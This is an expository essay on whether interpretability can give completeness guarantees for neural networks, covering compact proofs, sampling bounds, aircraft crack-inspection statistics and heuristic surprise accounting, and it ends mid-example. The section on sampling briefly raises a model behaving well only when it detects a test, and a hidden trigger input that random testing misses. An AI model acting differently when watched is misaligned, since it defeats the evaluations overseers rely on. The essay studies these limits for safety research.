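# Whether any completeness guarantee for neural network inspection is possible

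## What a completeness guarantee would have to say

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a large store of numbers. Training, not a programmer, sets these numbers, and nobody can tell what the network will do just by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by reverse-engineering the arithmetic into steps a person can follow. Such an inspection yields an explanation, which is an account of how a network's internal parts produce a behavior. Most explanations cover a small part of a network, and the remainder is everything they do not account for.

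A completeness guarantee is a justified statement that bounds how much an inspection has left out. Whether anyone can give one for networks of practical size is an open question. The question matters because an incomplete explanation can look exactly like a complete one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite work in which plausible explanations missed part of the mechanism or corresponded to nothing inside the network. They also cite two research groups that explained how a network solves the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid but described contradictory mechanisms.

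"Complete" has at least four meanings here, and evidence of completeness in one sense is often not evidence of it in another. Distinguishing these meanings requires some terms.

### The parts of a network

Training sets a network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, and they vary with the input. The network computes them in a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations and produces new ones.

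Language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly follow a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update that layer l makes to one token's list h as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

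The term a comes from the layer's attention heads. Each head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its weights determine which tokens it draws on and what it carries over. The term f comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's prediction for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

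A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behavior. For example, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some suppress the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name into the output.

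To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers ablate it: they replace its output with a reference value and see what changes. The result can depend on which value they choose. Using zero can break things unrelated to the behavior being studied, because later parts of the network may depend on the ablated part's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros, so they instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name repeats. An average can also be a value the part never produces. Rai and colleagues describe a part whose outputs all lie on a circle, so their average is at the center. Using the part's output from another input of the same kind avoids that problem. The choice of ablation matters for completeness because running a circuit "alone" means ablating everything else, so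 the circuit's score is always relative to how that was done.

### Four claims

Someone who calls an inspection complete may be claiming any of the following.

1. The network performs at least this well on a stated input distribution. (A performance claim.)
2. This list holds every part that the network uses for a stated behavior. (Circuit completeness.)
3. The chance of a stated bad output is about this much. (A probability claim.)
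4. The network contains no harmful mechanism of any kind. (A no-harm claim.)

An input distribution is the set of inputs that a claim is about, together with how likely each one is.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the performance claim into the form of a theorem. Draw an input t and its correct label l from the distribution, run the network M, and score the result with a function f. The claim is then that the average score is at least some number b:

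E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is a lower bound on accuracy. Given enough computing time, such a statement can be proved by running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues did this for 151 small networks that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. The same check is infeasible for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 different inputs of only 20 tokens. Researchers are therefore interested in compact proofs, which use an understanding of the network to shorten the check.

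The brute-force check also shows that a performance claim needs no explanation of how the network works, because the check uses only inputs and outputs. The claim is also an average, so a floor of 99.9% allows up to one wrong answer in a thousand. Those errors may be harmless and scattered at random, or they may all fall on the inputs that matter most.

A circuit is complete if it includes all the parts the network uses for a task, and a good score on the usual first test, faithfulness, does not establish this. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the behavior of the whole network. The circuit of Wang and colleagues reached 87% of the full network's score, measured as the average gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. But suppose a network contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running side by side, and gives the right answer whenever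 either one does. C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful, even though a list containing only C₁ omits half the parts the network uses.

So they ask for more. Take any set K of parts from the circuit C, remove it from both the circuit and the whole network M, and compare the average scores F. For every choice of K, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be all of C₁. The listed circuit is now empty and scores nothing, while the network carries on with C₂, and the gap exposes the omission. GPT-2 small really does contain spares of this sort. When Wang and colleagues ablated the main heads that copy the name, other heads took over and the score fell by only 5%. The catch is "every choice of K". A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could only try a selection.

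Even if a circuit passed on every subset, that would not show how often the behavior goes wrong on unusual inputs, or what the other 118 heads do with other kinds of text.

For the probability claim, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from an input distribution D and a yes-or-no property C of the output, and ask for

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

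Someone has to define the bad output formally, but the definition can rely on another model's judgment. Wu and Hilton suggest that "writes buggy code" could mean that a second language model ends its review of the code with a yes. The guarantee can also cover failures nobody has seen. If a network computed SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces one particular output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

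In principle, a performance claim can also limit the chance of a bad output. If f is 1 for every output except the bad one, where it is 0, then a floor of b on the average score means the bad output has a chance of at most 1 − b. Capping that chance at one in a billion, though, requires b to be within a billionth of 1. The two kinds of claim also differ in that a proved floor always holds, whereas an estimate says only "about" how likely the output is and can be too low or too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high wastes auditing effort on false alarms. In their tests on small transformers, the ranking of two leading methods could depend on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates.

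Most people who hope an inspection will show a network to be safe probably have the no-harm claim in mind. This claim names no behavior, and often no input distribution either. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sketched a way to work towards it by listing every feature in the network. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as a floppy ear in a photograph of a dog. With a full list, researchers could make statements about all features, which would give them a way to argue that certain kinds of circuit do not exist and to catch problems nobody had thought of. The obstacle is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons (its individual units). A list of the neurons is then no longer a list of the features, and it is hard even to tell how many features there are. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents listing the features as a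 significant step towards the no-harm claim. That description seems right, because someone with the full list would still have to recognize which combinations of features do harm.

Performance and probability claims cannot establish a no-harm claim, however many are combined, because each starts from a behavior that someone thought to name. A no-harm claim does not imply the others either, since a network with no harmful mechanism can still be bad at arithmetic or produce a bad output through ordinary error.

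### Cracks in metal parts

Engineers who inspect aircraft and spacecraft parts have worked on a version of this problem for decades. Their basic tool is the probability-of-detection curve, POD(a). *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), the US military's handbook on the subject, defines it as the fraction of existing flaws of size a that an inspection is expected to find. According to the handbook, the purpose is to determine "the largest crack the system can miss", not the smallest it can find.

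Drawing such a curve requires specimens whose flaws are already known. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) has engineers choose the type of flaw in advance, typically fatigue cracks made in a laboratory by loading the metal. It also requires flawless specimens, to measure false alarms, and at least ten inspectors. Each inspector's result is often summarized as a single crack size, a90/95, at which there is 95% confidence that the inspector finds at least 90% of cracks.

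This guarantee is real but narrow. According to Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size*, it no longer holds if the material or procedure changes. The same source points out that one inspection with 90% detection reduces the risk by about a factor of ten, while US regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To estimate which cracks remain in the part, engineers need to know both the detection rate and how common cracks of each size were before the inspection, as AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* explains.

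Researchers could use this procedure to evaluate a method for finding one named kind of flaw in a neural network, with networks in which they have planted the flaw as specimens. They could not make specimens for the no-harm claim, because it doesn't define a class of flaws. The claim also has no scale like crack length, on which more dangerous flaws are generally easier to find.

### What a clean test still permits

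NASA's standard method for demonstrating 90% detection with 95% confidence requires an inspector to find the flaws in all 29 flawed specimens. An inspector who detects 90% of such flaws would find all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, so a perfect score supports a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence.

The same arithmetic sets the baseline for neural networks. The cheapest way to learn about a network's behavior is sampling: run it on randomly drawn inputs and count the failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs, and n independent samples show no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

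n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. That is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It requires no access to the weights and no understanding of anything, and it holds for a network of any size, so a method that does look inside has to beat it to be worth the trouble.

After a million samples with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. In a system that answers a billion requests a day, that would allow 3,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion samples with no failures. With n samples, sampling can't distinguish between failure rates below about 1/n. Wu and Hilton note that the number of failures observed is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. At a billion requests a day, the first rate means a failure every ten days and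 the second means one every 270 million years.

All of this assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Wu and Hilton give two ways this assumption can fail. People deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

Suppose a network takes a 40-bit string as input and fails on exactly one of the 2^40 possible strings, about 1.1 trillion. A million random tests have about a one in 1.1 million chance of including that string, so the network will almost certainly pass. With a billion random requests a day, it would fail about once in three years, which many operators would accept. But a person who knows the string can make the network fail on every request they send. A tester sampling at random would need about 3.3 trillion runs for a 95% chance of finding the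 string. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text, and each additional character multiplies the number of runs by 256.

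## The case for proofs built from an understanding of the network

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every input, as brute force does, but with far less computation. A person who understands a network can sort its inputs into groups that the network treats alike, and then check each group once.

### A program and an argument

The theorem has the form of the performance claim above: the expected score on an input distribution is at least b. Its proof has two parts. C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that this number is never too high, whatever weights go into C:

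C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))] for every network M′

The bound b for a particular network M is C(M), the result of running C on M's weights. The complete proof is Q plus a record of that run. Q is tiny compared with the weights of any large network, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C. They don't count the time people spend studying the network beforehand, so a compact proof is quick to check but may have taken a very long time to find.

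Two trivial programs mark the ends of the range. One returns 0 for every network, which takes almost no computation but gives a vacuous bound, meaning one that is true but useless. The other is the brute-force check, which finds the exact score by running the network on every input. Intermediate bounds don't require any insight into the network either. Running it on half the inputs and counting the other half as failures gives a bound of up to 50%. Jason Gross, the lead author, whose background is in software verification, described this baseline to Filan in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. On this view, an explanation is worth something if it leads to a better bound than the baseline for the same amount of computation.

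Because Q covers all possible weights, a mistaken explanation cannot lead to a false bound. If someone designs C around a wrong idea of the network, C still returns a number no higher than the true score, though a disappointingly low one. However, Q applies to exact real numbers, while computers round, and Gross and colleagues left it to later work to prove that rounding does not make the bound false.

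### Charging the remainder at its worst

An ordinary ablation test tries one replacement for the remainder at a time, but a proof has to hold whatever the remainder does. C therefore gives the remainder the values that would lower the score most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. If the network would still get an input right, the proof counts it as correct. Otherwise the proof counts it as a failure, although the real network may get it right.

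The proof view addresses the worry about what an explanation leaves out, because C either computes each part's effect or assumes the worst about it. No valid proof can give a bound of 100% for the network that fails on a single 40-bit string, however well hidden the string is.

Such a proof accounts for the network's score, though, without necessarily listing its parts. In the earlier example, a network with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, answers correctly whenever either one does. A proof could establish a tight bound from C₁ alone, because nothing C₂ does can spoil the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that C₂ exists. Pessimal ablation limits how much the omitted parts can reduce performance on the stated task, but it doesn't establish circuit completeness.

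Trying every harmful value on every input would take longer than brute force. Gross and colleagues avoid this with relaxations, which replace the real inputs with a smaller set of artificial cases, chosen so that a good result on these cases implies a good result on all the real ones. They use an understanding of the network to find such a set.

### How a small transformer finds the largest number

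Their test case is the task from the brute-force check described earlier, picking the largest of four whole numbers, which they call Max-of-K with K = 4. Each number from 0 to 63 is one token. They chose K = 4 because it was the longest sequence they could feasibly check by brute force. Each network is about as simple as a transformer can be, with one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward block and a list of 32 numbers per token. They trained all 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the possible inputs.

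In such a network, the input can affect the output along three paths. The QK circuit sets how much weight the head gives to each token. The OV circuit determines what the head passes on from those tokens. The direct path carries the last token in the sequence to the output without going through the head. For each path, a researcher can multiply the weight matrices into a table with one row and one column per token, and read off what the path does.

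The attention table depends almost entirely on the size of the token that the head attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the weight by about 3.4. A table this regular is close to rank one, so multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row reproduces nearly all of it. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into such column-times-row pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, gives a first piece about 620 times as large as the second.

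For every token above about 6, the largest entry in its row of the copying table is the one that raises the token's own logit. The remaining parts, which depend on the order of the tokens or run along the direct path, are small. When Gross and colleagues set the order-dependent part of the attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

So on the input 10, 50, 47, 3, the head gives 50 about 40 times as much weight as 47, and far more than 40 times as much as 10 or 3. It then copies 50 to the output.

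### From 2^47 operations to 2^21

Brute force takes about 2^47 operations for one of these networks. Gross told Filan that the first big reduction in that number requires only one fact about how the network works, which is that it gets its answer by attending to a single token. The proof can treat everything else as error.

The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four tokens, so a mixture of distracting tokens does no more damage than the worst of them repeated. C therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different tokens, namely the largest, the last and one other. For the input 10, 50, 47, 3 these include 50, 47, 47, 3 and 50, 10, 10, 3. If the network gets all such sequences right, it must get the original right too. C also assumes the least favorable order of the tokens, so it doesn't have to check each order separately. The number of cases now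 grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whereas in brute force every extra token in the sequence multiplies it by 64. This "cubic" proof takes about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer than brute force.

To run in less than cubic time, C must avoid looping over triples of tokens, which requires using the rest of the explanation. Because the head gives little weight to small tokens, C can group all the tokens that fall short of the largest by at least a chosen gap and treat them all as the most harmful one. It can also handle the paths separately. For the direct path, it can find the worst effect of any last token once and use that in every case, instead of computing the effect for each pairing of last token and largest token.

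Each separation of this kind loses accuracy, because the worst cases on two paths may never occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. When y is 1, the first term is 10 and the second is about −10. When y is 0, both are about 0. The sum is always close to 0, but adding the minimum of each term gives about −10, which would require y to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The remedy is to calculate the second term's average for each y and move that average into the first term before taking the minimums. The bound is then close to 0. This helps only where a term varies a lot with one variable and little with the other, and the researchers know where that happens because they have studied the network.

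Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. The table shows a selection, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks. The fourth column gives each bound as a number of sequences, out of 64^4 = 16,777,216.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Sequences not proved correct | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 13,400 (all true errors) | 2^30 |
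| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 787,000 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 5.0 million | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, no averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 10.9 million | 2^13 |
| Rank-one attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 5.5 million | 2^12 |
| Rank-one attention, cruder error bound | 2^22 | 28.4% | 12.0 million | 2^12 |
| Simplified direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% | 6.2 million | 2^13 |
| Simplified direct path, cruder error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% | 16.8 million | 2^13 |
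| Attention matrices not multiplied out | 2^21 | 31.6% | 11.5 million | 2^12 |

Leaving out understanding of the network weakens the guarantee considerably. Without the averaging trick, the sub-cubic bound drops by half for about the same amount of computation. With a cruder bound on what the simplified direct path leaves out, the proof certifies about 57 sequences in all. Even with everything the researchers knew, moving from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic one loses the guarantee for a quarter of the inputs, while reducing computation by a factor of 16.

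The cubic proof is the best of the short proofs, but its bound of 95.31% leaves about 787,000 sequences unverified. The networks get only about 13,400 wrong on average, so for every real mistake, the proof also fails to verify about 58 sequences that the network answers correctly. This hardly matters with four tokens, because C works case by case and someone could run the network on the unverified sequences with about a twentieth of the computation that brute force needs.

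That solution stops working as sequences grow. Gross and colleagues reused the cubic proof on networks trained to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and proved average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Brute force for 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. This is strong evidence that understanding can substitute for exhaustive checking. But the gap between true and proved accuracy has grown from under 5 percentage points to about 11 for the networks with 20 numbers, whose true accuracy is about 99.5% as estimated by sampling, and more than 10^35 of their possible inputs remain unproved.

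Working case by case also makes the proof reusable. C bounds each group of inputs separately and then adds up the results, so the same proof can cover a different input distribution if one changes the weight of each group. It can even support a claim that no bad input exists, though Gross warned Filan that the bounds might then be much worse. Judging by the table, this is because an adversary would pick inputs from the groups that the proof could not clear.

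### Counting what is still unexplained

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much understanding a proof uses. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behavior in full if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so the network could assign any 64 logits to each of the 64^4 sequences, which leaves 64^5, or 2^30, free parameters. The cubic proof assumes that the network splits into its paths, which leaves only three tables of 64 by 64 and two of 4 by 64, for a total of 12,800 parameters, or about 2^14.

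Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The parts that were hard to shorten were also ones nobody understood well. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the copying table efficiently without multiplying out its matrices, which they attribute partly to not knowing how those matrices do the copying.

Among proofs that treat the attention table as rank one, networks whose table is closer to rank one get better bounds, so a more faithful explanation helps when the length of the proof stays the same. Across all the strategies taken together, however, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues reply that an explanation is a compression, and that compressing a network further usually loses more detail however good the explanation is. That seems fair, but it means that a low bound can come from either a poor explanation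 or a very short proof, and telling which requires looking at both the bound and the proof's length.

Proof length also matters because, as Gross pointed out to Filan, if faithfulness were the only test, the best explanation of a network would be the whole network. Counting the length of the proof rules this out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was found.

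### Proofs for group operations and modular addition

The grading has already settled one dispute. Researchers trained small networks to combine two elements of a group, for instance to work out which rearrangement of five objects results from doing one rearrangement after another. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same networks and concluded that the neurons sort the rearrangements into subsets called cosets.

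In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof. C builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It then computes the margin by which the idealized network's logit for the right answer exceeds the others, and bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. The symmetry in their explanation makes the margin the same for every input, so C can find it by running the idealized network once.

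The proof was tested on 100 networks with one hidden layer. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and this speed advantage grows with the size of the group. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. A proof based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

The new proof also gave a bound at or near 0% for roughly half the networks. Wu and colleagues looked into these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation in specific ways. In some, for example, a vector that should have been constant varied. They had not known this until the proofs failed. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without such departures.

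Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by intervening on the network's internals. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. This is probably the best evidence that proofs can reveal that an explanation is incomplete when experiments don't. But as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever designed C may have assumed the worst more often than necessary.

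Neither Max-of-K nor its proofs involve feed-forward blocks, which are harder because they are not linear. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had found that its feed-forward block of 512 neurons turns waves of one frequency into waves of twice that frequency, but had established this only by trying all the inputs. Yip and colleagues explained how. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an integral:

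∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, k is one of a few frequencies, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

This reduces the question of how well the block works to a textbook one about how far a sum of rectangles can be from the area under a curve. The computation needed to bound that error grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible values, and there is no need to run all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The proved error is smaller than the quantity computed, so the bound is not vacuous, but it isn't tight. Gross told Filan that nobody yet understands why the rectangles' overestimates and underestimates cancel as well as they do, and without an explanation, a proof can't use that cancellation to tighten the bound.

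### Attempts on language models

In all these cases, someone had to work out the proof by hand for one network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), of which Gross is a corresponding author, describes a method that could in principle be automated. It starts with a crosscoder, a second network that represents the activations of many layers as a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and reconstructs the activations from that list. The proof computes the score that the reconstructed activations would give, then bounds how far the real activations can be from the reconstructed ones.

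C must process features one by one, rather than inputs, to use less computation than brute force, and this works only to the extent that features do not interact. In ordinary crosscoders they interact a great deal. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that writes simple stories. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total feature input. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the rebuilt activations.

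The bounds are informative within a single feed-forward layer but vacuous for the full network, where errors carry over from each layer to the next. Four weeks into the project, Gross had told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the remainder rather than performance. Many explanations of language models describe a stand-in, either a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features, or a transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward block in the same way. Ladner and Althoff take a sentence and construct a region that covers every version of it with synonyms swapped in. They then use verification software to prove that, across that region, no number in the stand-in's output differs from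 the original's by more than some δ.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, δ is typically below 1, which is about as much as the same word swaps can change the model's own activations. In later layers, δ is larger, and loose proofs don't explain the increase, because a direct search for bad cases also finds larger differences there. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the bound in its objective cut δ by about 90%.

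Each guarantee covers only one layer and the region around one sentence. The researchers also derived the regions for later layers from sampled activations rather than from a proof about the earlier layers. Linking the layers into a proof about all of GPT-2 would require the guarantee at layer 6 to cover a region about five times larger than it does. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a faithful stand-in can still be incomplete, since it may have no feature for something unsafe. An auditor who reads only the features would then miss it, however small δ is.

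The same software can handle stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. *BlockCert* (2025) works at a similar scale and bounds how far a set of stand-ins for the blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B can drift from the original. A computer has checked the theorem, but it relies on two unproved quantities. The error of each block is measured on a set of test prompts, and the limit on how much each block can amplify an error is assumed. *BlockCert* explicitly makes no claim about all possible inputs. Among these works, the only informative bounds on whole-network performance are for single-layer networks.

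### Why Gross expects proofs to scale

Gross nonetheless told Filan that he had not hit anything that looked like "a fundamental total obstacle to scaling proofs up". One of his reasons is that a network can handle inputs it has never seen only by treating them like inputs it has seen. Wherever the network treats inputs alike, a proof can merge them into one case. In a language model, the first merges might be simple, such as two capitalizations of the same word.

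He also draws on experience with the small networks, where much of the work went into tedious bounds on the difference between an idealized network and the real one. He had feared that this part was specific to Max-of-K, but it carried over unchanged to group operations and modular addition. Whenever he got stuck while shortening the modular addition proof, he found that he had not understood the part of the network he was working on. If this holds in general, large networks are hard to prove things about mostly because they are hard to understand.

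Gross said that compact proofs, taken at face value as a measure of understanding, show existing interpretability work to be horrible. He expects that most explanations more complicated than "the network treats these two inputs the same" would make a bound for a large model vacuous. He compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. Describing the processes of growth isn't enough. One would also have to go through every poison that could kill the person, including some that are lethal in minute doses, and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time studying the structure a network has and little time ruling out other structure.

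Ruling it out is hard mainly because of noise, the small leftover numbers that seem to do nothing. They usually average out, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up in the same direction. Gross distinguishes noise that serves no purpose on any input from noise that comes from circuits doing useful work on other inputs. He advises projects that try to remove the first kind by training the network a little further. The second kind can't simply be deleted, so he hopes to borrow from derandomization, a branch of computer science that replaces random choices with systematic ones. For example, random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so features stored along them barely interfere. But confirming this means comparing every pair, which is slow. If the network stored its features along directions laid out by a rule, a short argument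 could cover all the pairs at once.

Both remedies change the network, so the proof would be about a new network, built to be easier to prove things about, and the old one would remain as opaque as before. A developer could release the new network instead, provided that it performs as well. Ladner and Althoff similarly suggest that developers retrain parts of a language model until the guarantees for its layers fit together. An outside inspector who has to judge a finished network cannot do this.

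## The case for heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A compact proof has to assume the worst about every part of the network that it doesn't compute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, considers this standard too strict for large networks. ARC proposes instead to assume that the remainder has no structure that matters, make a best guess, and revise it when someone points out more structure. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Jacob Hilton, ARC, 2024) calls such a guess a heuristic explanation. A best guess puts no bound on the remainder, so ARC needs another way to tell whether an explanation has left something out. It proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a behavior still looks like a coincidence to someone who knows the explanation.

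### The presumption of independence

Hilton gives the decimal digits of pi as one example. They follow from a fixed definition, so none is random, and it is extremely hard to prove how often each digit from 0 to 9 occurs in the long run. But nobody has pointed out a pattern that favors one digit over another, so the best guess is that a tenth of the digits are 0. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* argues that if 11% of the digits were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

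Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give the general rule. If nobody knows anything about how two quantities X and Y are related, assume that the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Treating two events as independent means multiplying their probabilities. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. The estimate changes as people notice connections between the two events. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

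Such an estimate is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 gives the same count, and predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs of primes. But one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. This is a serious problem for a completeness guarantee, which is supposed to cover overlooked connections.

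Interpretability researchers already rely on the presumption, usually without saying so. Hilton gives the example of an image-recognition network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume there isn't one until somebody finds it.

ARC has also produced a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K networks from the previous section. It roughly follows the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are.

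Learning more doesn't always improve a heuristic estimate. Suppose A, B and C are unknown values, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1, but if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. That matters if the person presenting the explanation wants the network to pass inspection.

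ARC wants a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns the best guess given those arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no program with all six properties, and their own attempt for logic circuits often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that the program should not be able to predict its own errors.

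The essay *steelmanning heuristic arguments* withdraws a blanket objection to such a program and treats a combined theory of logic and statistics as worth looking for, though still missing. In it, a researcher who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial describes leaving convinced that the two were separate subjects that no single formal language would combine.

### Scoring an explanation in bits

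Sometimes a mismatch between an estimate and a search suggests that the estimate is missing something. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the presumption of independence predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many overall. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

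Surprise accounting turns this kind of hint into a score. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. Hilton scores an explanation by adding two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term in surprise accounting counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the network's behavior still is given those facts. Hilton compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Compact proofs provide no way to convert between length and tightness, but surprise accounting measures both of its terms in bits, so explanations can be ranked by their total.

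Total surprise also determines what counts as an explanation. If a network has memorized a list of facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of how it works as long as no other explanation has a lower total, even though the table may seem superficial.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT on a wire reverses its value. The top and bottom halves of the circuit are each a tree of seven gates that reduces the same eight inputs to four values, then two, then one. A final gate combines the two results. The gates and NOTs look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

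| What the explanation notices | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so each contributes 1 bit.

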